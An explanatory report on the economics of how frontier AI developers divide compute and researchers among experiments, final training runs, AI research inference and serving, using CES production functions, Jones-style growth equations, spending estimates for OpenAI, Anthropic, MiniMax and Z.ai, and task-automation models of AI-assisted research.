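# How Frontier AI Developers Divide Labour and Compute: Economic Models of Research Returns, Profit and Algorithmic Progress

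## Researchers, compute and the production of better algorithms

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their two main inputs are skilled people and compute, which is time on the specialised chips that train and run those models. Both are expensive, and an hour of chip time used for one purpose cannot be used for another. A developer therefore has to divide its compute among researchers' experiments, training the next model, running AI systems that do research themselves, and serving paying customers. Economists have begun to model that decision with tools they first built to explain the growth of whole economies.

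### Four uses of compute

Developers use experimental compute for the exploratory work that comes before a released model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) write that developers run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data (training material that AI models produce), test which ideas work and train models that they never release. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, notes that people in the field often call the runs that prepare for a large training run "derisking runs".

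Training compute here means only the compute for the final run that produces the released model. These runs made up roughly a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, so dividing compute into just training and serving omits the largest item, the rest of that research and development spending.

Running a trained model is called inference, and developers do it for two purposes. Serving compute runs models for customers and brings in revenue, while research inference compute runs models that work for the developer's own research staff. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announces a family of models, describes researchers using the new model to diagnose failures, optimise training systems, run experiments and interpret results. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. It did not publish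 the share itself, and cautioned that such adoption figures do not measure research progress on their own. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise describes a company that delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems.

The boundaries between these uses are unclear. Generating synthetic data means running a trained model, but Denain and Wu count it as exploration, while AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a 2025 projection of how a leading developer might use its chips, puts it in a separate category. Outsiders also don't know where OpenAI draws the line between "training" and "research" compute in its accounts, so Epoch AI had to add the two together.

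The other input is researchers, who think of changes to a model's design or training data, choose which to test, write the code, work out why runs fail, and judge whether a gain in a small experiment will hold in a large one. When AI systems do some of this work, economic models measure it in the same unit as human labour. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) multiplies research inference compute by the amount of work each unit can do to get AI labour in researcher-equivalents. If one chip does a tenth of a researcher's work on the tasks AI can perform, 1,000 chips supply 100 researcher-equivalents.

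### Algorithmic efficiency

Much of this research aims at better algorithms, meaning better methods for turning compute into a capable model. The usual measure is algorithmic efficiency, A, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. A doubles when the same performance needs half the compute.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods reduced the compute needed to match the loss GPT-2 reached in its initial training (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by a factor of 700. A therefore rose 700-fold, or about nine and a half doublings. A fuller measure would cover what models can do beyond predicting text, and would allow for methods that help large models more than small ones.

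A concerns the compute needed to train a model. The amount of AI labour a developer can get from its chips depends instead on the compute needed to run the finished model. Tadepalli uses A more loosely, for a general level of AI technology that determines both the range of tasks AI can do and how efficiently it runs.

### How inputs combine

A production function relates quantities of inputs to the output they yield. Here the inputs are researchers, AI labour and experimental compute. They yield research output, R, which is the combined effective research effort of a period. For illustration, suppose R = √(L × E), where L is the number of researchers and E is the number of units of experimental compute. Then 100 researchers with 100 units of compute yield an R of 100.

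The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with the other inputs fixed. In this example, a 101st researcher adds about half a unit of R. With 400 researchers and the same compute, another researcher adds only a quarter of a unit, because each has less compute to work with.

Elasticity measures the same response as the percentage change in output when one input rises by 1 per cent. The elasticity of R with respect to L is (∂R/∂L)·(L/R), the marginal product times the ratio of input to output. Here, 1 per cent more researchers means 0.5 per cent more research output, so the elasticity is 0.5 whether the developer employs 100 researchers or 400. Economists like elasticities because they can stay constant in this way and because they do not depend on the units used to count researchers or chips.

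A constant elasticity is a special case, though, and a rather convenient one. How far extra labour can make up for missing compute depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. The standard way to write this down is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, which Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply to AI research:

R = [γ·E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

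The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute relative to labour. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, so its limit, the Cobb–Douglas function R = E^γ·L^(1−γ), is used instead. The square-root example is this function with γ = 1/2.

With the same equal weights and 100 units of each input, R is 100. If labour then rises tenfold while compute stays fixed, R rises to 316 at σ = 1 and to 433 at σ = 2, where the inputs are substitutes. At σ = 0.5, where they are complements, R reaches only 182, and adding more labour cannot raise it above 200. People call this ceiling a compute bottleneck, and it exists whenever σ is below 1.

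It is not obvious from reasoning alone which case describes AI research. Whitfill and Wu give an intuition for each. More labour might reduce the compute needed, since careful researchers design better experiments, choose better among them and learn more from small runs. Or ideas might eventually need tests that use a lot of compute, however clever the researchers are, in which case extra ideas would have to wait for chips.

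### From research to progress

A production function for R does not yet say how fast algorithms improve. For that step nearly all of this literature borrows an equation from the economics of growth:

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the rate at which algorithmic efficiency rises, and δ is a constant that makes the units match. The equation comes from *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995). Growth models of the time implied that an economy with more researchers would grow faster, but Jones argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicted this. His modified model lets past discoveries affect how hard the next one is. Some papers write the exponent on A as φ instead of 1−β, but Jones points out in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021) that the two forms are equivalent.

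The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort, or "stepping on toes". Two teams may unknowingly pursue the same idea, in which case the second adds little. If λ is 1, doubling research output, R, in a given month doubles progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling R multiplies progress by the square root of two, a rise of about 41 per cent.

The parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, δ·R^λ·A^(−β). When β is above zero, the same research effort produces a smaller percentage gain as A rises. At β = 1, doubling A halves the growth rate that a fixed amount of research yields. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, compares research in the harsher cases to fishing in a pond stocked with only 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. But earlier discoveries also give later researchers tools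 to work with. When β is between 0 and 1, that help is strong enough to make each absolute step easier, but not to keep percentage gains at the same rate. When β is above 1, even the absolute steps get harder.

AI researchers have already made some of the easy discoveries, which can't be made again. Tadepalli gives two examples: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

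Computer chips are a long-run example of a positive β. The density of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35 per cent a year from 1971 to 2010, doubling about every two years. According to Jones, maintaining that pace at the end of the period took 18 times the research effort of the early 1970s, which implies a β of about 0.2 if λ is 1. The corresponding figure for the productivity of the whole US economy is about 3, so a value of β estimated in one field may not apply to another.

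If the growth rate of A is constant, R^λ must rise exactly as fast as A^β, so λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. Steady growth therefore depends on the two parameters only through their ratio, λ/β. This ratio is the return to research, meaning the number of doublings of A per doubling of R. It was about five for chip density and about one third for the US economy. The ratio is also the easiest quantity to estimate, because it requires only two growth rates. However, those growth rates cannot separate λ from β, and the method fails when progress is speeding up or slowing down.

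The distinction between λ and β still matters for a developer that reorganises its research. Suppose research output has been growing steadily, and a better allocation permanently doubles it relative to its old path. With λ = 0.5, progress is at first 41 per cent faster. The easier ideas then run out sooner, and growth gradually returns to its old rate, but A ends up permanently higher than on its old path by a factor of 2^(λ/β). Jones derives the same pattern, a change in the level but not in the long-run growth rate, for an economy that moves people into research. The result assumes that the later growth of research inputs does not depend on A, which becomes less plausible as AI systems take over research work.

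### Three aims that look alike

"Allocating compute well" can mean at least three things, and the literature slides between them rather easily.

One problem for a developer is how to assign a given number of researchers and a given amount of research compute to tasks so that research output, R, is as high as possible. Prices don't affect this choice. The developer keeps moving compute from one task to another as long as this raises R. Tadepalli assumes that developers allocate their researchers and research inference compute to maximise R, and says this assumption is consistent with profit maximisation. His model leaves out experimental and training compute, so it doesn't cover how developers split compute among those uses.

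Another aim is to obtain a given amount of research at the lowest cost. Prices matter here because the developer chooses which inputs to buy. Suppose that, in the square-root example, a researcher and a unit of compute each cost $1 million a year. A developer with 160 researchers and 40 units of compute spends $200 million a year and, if it organises them perfectly, gets an R of 80. It achieves the first aim but not the second, because 80 researchers and 80 units of compute would produce the same research for $160 million. When the cost is as low as possible, the last dollar spent on researchers adds as much to R as the last dollar spent on compute.

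Neither aim determines how much research to do. In the example, an R of 100 costs at least $200 million and an R of 200 at least $400 million, and a developer can be efficient at either level. The choice between them depends on the third aim, profit. The extra 100 units of research cost an efficient developer $200 million, so a profit-maximising developer would add them if they brought in $300 million but not if they brought in $150 million. If the developer's stock of chips is fixed, it loses the revenue a chip was earning from customers when it moves that chip to research. A profit-maximising developer will therefore usually keep R well below the maximum that its total stock of chips could support, while still wasting none of the compute it assigns to research.

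Whitfill and Wu use this separation, splitting a developer's problem into a static part and a dynamic part. The static part is to reach a chosen amount of research at the lowest cost, using staff and research compute. The dynamic part is to choose that amount, along with the amounts of training and inference compute. An economist can therefore study how people and compute combine in research without knowing whether the developer is doing the right amount of it.

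### Reading returns from spending

That convenience is why the allocation matters to anyone forecasting AI progress. Outsiders cannot double a laboratory's researchers and observe the result, but they can sometimes see its spending. If the laboratory is pursuing the second aim, they can use that spending to infer returns.

A developer that minimises cost buys each input up to the point where its price is proportional to its marginal product. Its spending on that input is therefore proportional to marginal product times quantity. If doubling every input doubles R, these products add up to R, so each input's share of total cost equals the elasticity of R with respect to that input. Cunningham and colleagues note that this condition is not restrictive, because λ can absorb any shortfall. They use the result to estimate the growth of research output as an average of the growth rates of its inputs,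 weighted by what developers spend on each.

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ similarly, from how developers respond to prices. If wages rise fourfold relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising developer doubles its compute per researcher when σ is 0.5 and raises it sixteenfold when σ is 2.

All of this assumes that developers choose the right mix of researchers and compute. Cunningham and colleagues concede that when they do not, cost shares reflect what a company believes about its marginal products, which may be inaccurate. The developer with 160 researchers and 40 units of compute spends 80 per cent of its budget on people, though the true elasticity of research output with respect to labour is 0.5. A forecaster who used the budget share as the elasticity would expect a tenfold increase in labour, for example from AI systems, to multiply research output by 6.3, when the true figure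 is 3.2.

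## Where developers' compute and money go

Developers disclose little about how they divide their spending, so most of the available figures are estimates. Many come from Epoch AI, which bases them on press reports, company filings and the technical details of released models.

### Final training runs

Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024. About $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5, and the rest went to exploratory work.

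One company's spending in one year could be an exception. In January 2026, two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and disclosed their spending on R&D compute, which let Denain and Wu repeat the analysis.

| Developer | Spending period | R&D compute | Share on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
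| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

Every company spent less than a quarter of the money on final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar share for OLMo 3, a family of openly published language models.

The Chinese totals come from the companies' own accounts, but the cost of the final runs is an estimate. Denain and Wu started from the number of arithmetic operations that each model's training took and converted it to dollars:

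cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assume that models are trained on Nvidia's H800 chip, which can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second at the usual numerical precision. They take utilisation, the fraction of that peak speed a run achieves in practice, to be mostly between 15 and 35 per cent in a model's initial training, and the price of a chip to be mostly between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour. A run of 10^24 operations would cost $1.2 million with the highest utilisation and lowest price in those ranges, and $5.6 million with the lowest utilisation and highest price. Companies also spend R&D money months before a model comes out, so Denain and Wu matched each spending period to the models that appeared one quarter later.

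MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on its video generator, Hailuo 02. The company disclosed too little for a precise estimate of the model's training cost, which could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 per cent, but this understates the true figure because the total still includes R&D spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its reported spending covers fees to outside compute suppliers but omits the hardware it owns.

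Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to spend relatively more on final runs, because they can copy ideas that the leaders have already tested. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. The data support the claim that final runs are a minority of R&D compute spending, but they cover only three companies and have wide error bars, so they can't explain the differences between developers.

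These are also shares of spending, which differ from shares of computation. Engineers tune a final run to keep its chips busy, whereas experiments leave chips idle between runs, during debugging and after a job fails. If final runs achieve 30 per cent utilisation and experiments 15 per cent, final runs that take 10 per cent of the spending perform 18 per cent of the operations. But spending may be the better guide for a developer deciding how to use its chips, because a chip reserved by one team is unavailable to others even when it is idle.

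### Research and serving

Serving customers takes a large and probably growing part of OpenAI's compute budget. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) cites press reports that OpenAI spent $2.4 billion on inference compute and hosting in 2024. That is about a third of the total, with R&D compute making up the other $5 billion.

The calculation for 2025 starts from OpenAI's revenue of about $13.1 billion and gross margin of 33 per cent, so the company kept a third of its revenue after paying for the compute that ran its models for users. That compute therefore cost about $8.8 billion, and OpenAI spent 40 to 50 per cent of this on people who use its products for free.

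The amount left for research is less certain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. Subtracting serving costs leaves about $7 billion for research, a little under half. But when Sevilla and colleagues divide up staff costs, they assume that serving takes 40 per cent of OpenAI's compute, which would imply a compute budget of $22 billion, with $13 billion for research. The 40 per cent may predate March 2026, when they raised their estimate of serving costs. Estimates of OpenAI's research compute can differ by a factor of nearly two, even though it is the developer with the most public financial data.

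Only part of OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 has become public, through a leak. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, the accounts show costs of $34 billion, close to half of which OpenAI paid to Microsoft. Those payments don't show how much it spent on compute, because Microsoft both supplies OpenAI with compute and takes a share of its revenue. The $34 billion total is about $10 billion more than Sevilla and colleagues allow for R&D (about $15 billion) and serving together. Marketing, administration and Microsoft's revenue share explain part of the gap, but the R&D figure may also be too low.

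The balance between research and serving also depends on the period. From August to December 2025, while GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model, the company earned about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on serving. It spent about $5 billion on R&D in the four months before the launch. Whether this balance makes commercial sense depends on what the research earns later.

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on chips that aren't counted as OpenAI's. Epoch AI estimates that including this work would raise OpenAI's total compute by around 25 per cent, or 50 per cent at most. If serving took 40 per cent of the compute that OpenAI controls, counting the extra 25 per cent would raise serving's share to 52 per cent.

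### How much compute each developer has

Epoch AI measures developers' stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak computing power. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had an electrical capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses the power needs of different chips and an assumed mix of them to convert this to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 10 to 15 per cent of the AI compute operating in the world.

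The reported $16 billion provides a rough check on the price range that Denain and Wu use. OpenAI's stock grew from about 400,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million during 2025, an average of around 900,000 if it grew at a constant percentage rate. The spending therefore comes to about $2 an hour per H100-equivalent, well within their range.

Anthropic probably had at least 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, had 600,000 to 700,000. Google DeepMind's stock could be anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, a later set of estimates. The range is wide because Google owns far more chips than that and divides them among DeepMind, cloud customers and products such as recommendation systems. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but this half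 includes compute used to serve companies that pay for DeepMind's own Gemini models. Meta's compute is hard to divide for a similar reason, since much of it is used to choose posts and advertisements for social media users.

Together these five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, so for a while their compute budgets could grow faster than the world's supply of chips if they took a larger share of it.

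### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic has had to disclose more than OpenAI because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. It released its prospectus on 26 October 2026, added third-quarter results on 2 November and filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November.

Compute is Anthropic's largest operating expense. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that it cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion. In the third quarter, revenue rose to $17 billion and operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, found that nearly $10 billion of the third-quarter expenses went on compute and infrastructure.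 Compute's share of operating expenses thus rose from about 53 to about 57 per cent. The third-quarter share would be about 64 per cent without $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations.

The jump overstates how many more chips Anthropic had to work with. The company blamed its $567 million operating loss mainly on compute bought under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts this short-term compute at about $5 billion, roughly half of the quarter's compute spending. Anthropic is replacing it with long-term capacity over time. By November, the company had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure.

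These totals cover both research and serving. Anthropic earned slightly more than two dollars for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter, but that ratio doesn't measure the margin on serving, because Anthropic used some of the compute to train models or run experiments.

Estimates for 2025 have a similar gap. The press had reported that Anthropic expected revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion before items such as interest and tax, which implies spending of $9.7 billion. *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (awesomecapital, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that $6.8 billion of this, or 70 per cent, was for compute. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* lists staff costs separately for MiniMax and Z.ai, but Epoch AI could not isolate them for Anthropic.

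### What researchers cost

Economists use labour's share of research spending as a guide to its elasticity. At OpenAI, that share depends mostly on how one counts the stock it gives staff. Sevilla and colleagues used US work visa applications to estimate an average base salary of $310,000 in 2025, and added 40 per cent for benefits. For about 3,500 employees, the average headcount in late 2025, this comes to about $1.5 billion a year. OpenAI also awarded its staff $6 billion in stock in 2025, four times as much.

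Sevilla and colleagues assume that staff time is divided in the same way as compute, so they assign 40 per cent of staff costs to running models and 60 per cent to R&D. On that split, research staff cost about $0.9 billion without stock pay and $4.5 billion with it. Research compute cost $7 billion to $13 billion, so labour's share of the combined total is 6 to 11 per cent without stock pay and 25 to 39 per cent with it. The higher range is close to an older estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that researchers' pay made up around a third of the cost of training models.

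Including stock seems right in principle, since OpenAI would have to offer something else of value to keep the same people. But the value of shares in a fast-growing private company can change quickly, which would change labour's measured share even if the work stayed the same. The 60 per cent is also a guess, because nobody outside the company knows how many of its employees do research.

### Growth of compute and staff

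Developers' compute has grown faster than their workforces. OpenAI's data-centre capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, from 0.2 to 0.6 and then 1.9 gigawatts. Because newer chips do more work per watt, OpenAI's computing power grew even faster, about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025.

Josh You finds that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's has grown about threefold a year. The company plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple what it spent in 2025.

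Staff numbers at frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues. OpenAI grew more slowly, from 3,000 employees in mid-2025 to 4,000 at the end of the year, or about 1.8-fold a year. By then it had about 425 H100-equivalents per employee, a ratio that was more than doubling every year.

All of these headcounts include salespeople, lawyers and administrators. If a developer adds commercial staff faster than researchers, total headcount overstates the growth of research labour.

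The leading developers' compute can't grow faster than the world's supply indefinitely. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's AI compute and quadruple their stocks each year, while the world's stock triples. Within five years they would have about 80 per cent of the world's AI compute. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the industry can build chips and data centres.

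### The unknown cost of running AI researchers

Outsiders know less about research inference than about any other use of developers' compute. The main public evidence is still OpenAI's July 2026 statement that internal coding inference had grown 100-fold as a share of research compute in six months, which means the share doubled about every 27 days.

A share that grew 100-fold could have risen from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent. We can infer only that it started at 1 per cent or less, since it can't exceed 100 per cent at the end. The figure also covers only coding, so it may leave out AI systems that do other research work.

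Cunningham and colleagues assume that research inference is still a small share of research spending and that total research inputs triple each year. The estimated return to research depends heavily on the assumed share. If OpenAI's research compute doubled in those six months, in line with fourfold annual growth, its compute for coding inference rose about 200-fold. If coding inference averaged 1 per cent of research spending over the period, and other inputs tripled each year, the spending-weighted growth of all inputs would be about 3.3-fold a year. If it averaged 10 per cent, growth would be nearly eightfold a year. For a given pace of algorithmic progress, the higher growth rate would nearly halve the estimated return to research.

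Anthropic has begun to publish some data on how it allocates compute. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides a snapshot, along with measures of how much R&D the company's AI systems perform and how well it oversees them. Wheatley (2026) covered the release on 17 September in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if developers agree to slow down, so the snapshot may not stay representative for long.

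Other evidence stays confidential even when outsiders have seen it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Every developer has the same motive to withhold data on what makes research productive.

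*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company record the chip-hours of every workload and label the workload as R&D, external inference, internal inference or another type. Outsiders could then track how the division of compute changes over time. The percentages in the paper's sample disclosures are invented examples.

Even a complete record of this kind would leave out wages. To calculate the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems as researchers, an outsider would need the costs of research inference and research staff, based on the same definition of research. Cunningham and colleagues looked for that share in September 2026 and found no data from any developer.

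## Dividing research tasks between people and AI

The value of running AI systems as researchers depends on both how much of the research they can do and how much compute a developer gives them. The growth equation introduced earlier treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He instead divides research into tasks, some of which AI can't do however much compute it has.

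### Tasks as complements

In Tadepalli's model, tasks lie along a line from 0 to 1. AI can do a share α of them, and only people can do the rest. The effort on an automatable task is ℓ + νz, where ℓ is the number of researchers on it, z is the number of chips and ν is the inference efficiency, in researcher-equivalents per chip. The effort on a human-only task is ℓ. The developer has a fixed number of researchers, L, and a fixed stock of research inference compute, which supplies X researcher-equivalents of AI labour. When he applies the model to data, Tadepalli weights each task by the time it takes a person, so α becomes a share of working hours.

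Within an automatable task, people and AI are therefore perfect substitutes. Across tasks, effort combines with an elasticity of substitution σ below 1, so the tasks are complements:

R = (∫ r(i)^((σ−1)/σ) di)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here r(i) is the effort on task i. At σ = 0.5 the formula gives the harmonic mean, an average that gives more weight to low values. Efforts of 10 and 30 on two tasks have a harmonic mean of 15, compared with 20 when the same total effort is split evenly.

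### Who does what

Suppose a developer assigns 1,000 researchers, and AI labour equivalent to 4,000 more, to 100 tasks of equal size so as to maximise research output, R. With σ = 0.5, R is 100 times the harmonic mean of effort per task. Without AI, each task gets 10 researchers and R is 1,000.

Suppose AI can do 50 of the tasks. The developer puts all its AI labour into those 50, since AI adds nothing to the others. Each extra unit of effort on a task adds less than the one before, so the developer does best by spreading the AI labour evenly, which gives each of these tasks 80 researcher-equivalents. For the same reason, it spreads its researchers evenly over the other 50 tasks, with 20 on each.

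The developer keeps its researchers on the tasks that AI can't do. Moving some of them to the automatable tasks would lower R, because those tasks already get four times as much effort as the human-only tasks.

As α rises, the same AI labour has to cover more tasks and the same researchers have fewer to cover. With 60 automatable tasks, each gets 67 researcher-equivalents and each human-only task gets 25. With 80 automatable tasks, every task gets 50. The two blocks are level when α equals

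α* = X/(L+X)

which is AI's share of all the labour available, or 0.8 in this case.

Above α*, some people return to automatable tasks. If AI could do 90 tasks and worked on them alone, each would get only 44 researcher-equivalents, while the ten human-only tasks would get 100 researchers each. The developer does better by moving 500 researchers, or αL − (1−α)X, to the automatable tasks, so that every task again gets 50 researcher-equivalents. R stays at L + X, or 5,000, as α rises further.

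Below the threshold, research output is

R = [α^(1/σ)·X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This is a CES function like the one Whitfill and Wu apply to AI research, with AI labour in place of experimental compute. But its weights depend on α, so they shift from people to AI as AI becomes more capable.

The formula also implies a ceiling. If AI labour became unlimited while α stayed the same, R would approach

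L/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

At α = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the ceiling is four times what the researchers could produce alone. Half of the tasks no longer need people, so each remaining task gets twice as many researchers, which doubles R. R doubles again because abundant work on the automated half partly makes up for scarce work on the other half. If σ were zero, this second doubling would not happen and the ceiling would be only twice L.

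| Automated share (α) | Research output (R) | Elasticity of R to AI labour | Marginal product of a researcher | Marginal product of a researcher-equivalent of AI | Ceiling with unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 1,538 | 0.02 | 1.51 | 0.01 | 1,563 |
| 0.4 | 2,500 | 0.10 | 2.25 | 0.06 | 2,778 |
| 0.5 | 3,200 | 0.20 | 2.56 | 0.16 | 4,000 |
| 0.6 | 4,000 | 0.36 | 2.56 | 0.36 | 6,250 |
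| 0.7 | 4,706 | 0.58 | 1.99 | 0.68 | 11,111 |
| 0.8 | 5,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 25,000 |

When α is low, output is close to the ceiling, so extra AI labour adds almost nothing. A 10 per cent increase in AI labour raises R by less than 0.2 per cent when AI can do a fifth of the tasks, and by about 8 per cent when it can do four fifths.

### The value of a researcher

As α rises, a researcher's marginal product increases from 1 to a peak of about 2.6 when α is near 0.55, then falls back to 1 when α reaches 0.8. It rises and then falls because automation affects the value of human labour in two opposing ways.

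When AI takes over a task, that task gets far more effort than before and R rises. The human-only tasks then limit a larger research operation, so an extra person on them adds more. But the same 1,000 researchers are also spread over fewer tasks. As α rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the number of people on each human-only task goes from 20 to 50, so one more person makes less difference. The gain in R outweighs this crowding only when α is below about 0.55.

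The marginal product stops falling at 1 because AI labour is still scarce, so an extra researcher who joins an automatable task frees one researcher-equivalent of AI for other work. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) applies the same logic to a whole economy in which AI can do every kind of work. Once compute performs all the tasks essential to growth, output becomes additive in compute and labour, as R does above α*. People whose work AI also does then earn the value of the compute they save.

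The marginal product of AI labour rises with α, without such a peak, until it equals that of people at α*. It rises because a higher α lets the developer move AI labour from tasks that already have plenty of it to tasks that have little. Beyond α*, both marginal products stay at 1. If the number of chips and inference efficiency are fixed, the return to research inference compute follows the same path.

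The developer's wages need not match these marginal products. At α = 0.5, one more researcher adds 16 times as much to R as one more researcher-equivalent of AI, and at α = 0.6 about seven times as much. If researchers cost less than that multiple of the price of equivalent AI, the developer would want to hire more of them, but Tadepalli's model holds the amounts of human and AI labour fixed.

### Doing more tasks or doing them more cheaply

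AI can improve by learning to do more tasks, which raises α, or by doing the same tasks with less compute, which raises inference efficiency and hence X. Tadepalli calls these capability and efficiency, and they have quite different effects on research.

In the example with α at 0.5, doubling inference efficiency raises AI labour from 4,000 to 8,000 researcher-equivalents but research output only from 3,200 to 3,556. Raising α to 0.6 instead, with efficiency unchanged, raises output to 4,000. Efficiency gains alone cannot raise output above 4,000 while α stays at 0.5.

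The order reverses at α = 0.8, where AI that can do more tasks adds nothing because there is no spare AI labour to put on them. Doubling efficiency raises R from 5,000 to 8,333 and moves the threshold up to 0.89, which makes further gains in capability useful again. Because each kind of progress depends on the other, Tadepalli concludes that neither alone can sustain an acceleration.

Capability gains beyond the peak lower researchers' marginal product because they make people less scarce. Efficiency gains make people scarcer, so they never lower it while researchers work only on human-only tasks. At α = 0.5, doubling efficiency raises researchers' marginal product from 2.56 to 3.16, and unlimited AI labour would raise it to 4. At α = 0.8, doubling efficiency raises it from 1 back to about 2.8.

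The threshold can also matter early on, when a developer has little AI labour. Suppose AI can do half of all tasks but the developer runs only 500 researcher-equivalents. Then α* is one third, people do much of the automatable work, and R is 1,500. Each AI researcher-equivalent adds as much as a person until the developer runs 1,000. Beyond that point, all the people are already working on human-only tasks, and the return to AI labour starts to fall. A developer that sees steady returns from its first AI researchers can't assume they will stay steady as it runs more.

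### A fixed budget instead of fixed stocks

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses almost the same structure for research in any field. (He isn't the Charles Jones who wrote the growth equation.) His model's parameters are the share of tasks machines do, their productivity on those tasks, and the strength of bottlenecks. The bottleneck parameter equals (σ−1)/σ, so his most common value, −1, corresponds to σ = 0.5.

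The main difference is that his research organisation has a fixed budget, with which it hires people and buys machines at given prices. Machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. The organisation gives a task to a machine only if the machine produces more per dollar than a person. An AI system that can do a task but costs too much to run doesn't count as automating it.

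When spending is divided optimally between people and machines, a 1 per cent rise in machine productivity speeds up progress by a percentage equal to the machines' share of spending. This holds only for small improvements. As machines get better at a fixed set of tasks, their share of spending falls, and so does the benefit of improving them further. Benjamin Jones takes a machine share of one third, roughly the non-labour share of research spending in US and OECD statistics. At σ = 0.5, infinitely productive machines would then make progress only 2.25 times as fast. If AI did only half of the machine tasks and the other machines did not improve, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

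If a developer couldn't change the number of researchers it employs, unlimited machine labour would raise its output only 1.5-fold, with the same machine share and σ = 0.5. The other factor of 1.5 in Benjamin Jones's result comes from hiring more researchers with the money saved on machines. It seems reasonable to assume that one laboratory in a large economy could do this, and Jones points out that research and development is only about 3 per cent of the US economy. The assumption is less plausible for all frontier developers at once, because they compete for a small group of experienced people.

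Progress speeds up more when AI takes over a larger share of research tasks. If infinitely productive AI took over a quarter of the tasks people now do, progress would be up to four times as fast. If it took over 90 per cent, progress could be 225 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over at least about half of human research tasks, however productive it is. If AI took over 60 per cent, machine productivity would have to rise about 100-fold to reach that speed-up, but at 80 per cent it would have to rise only about tenfold.

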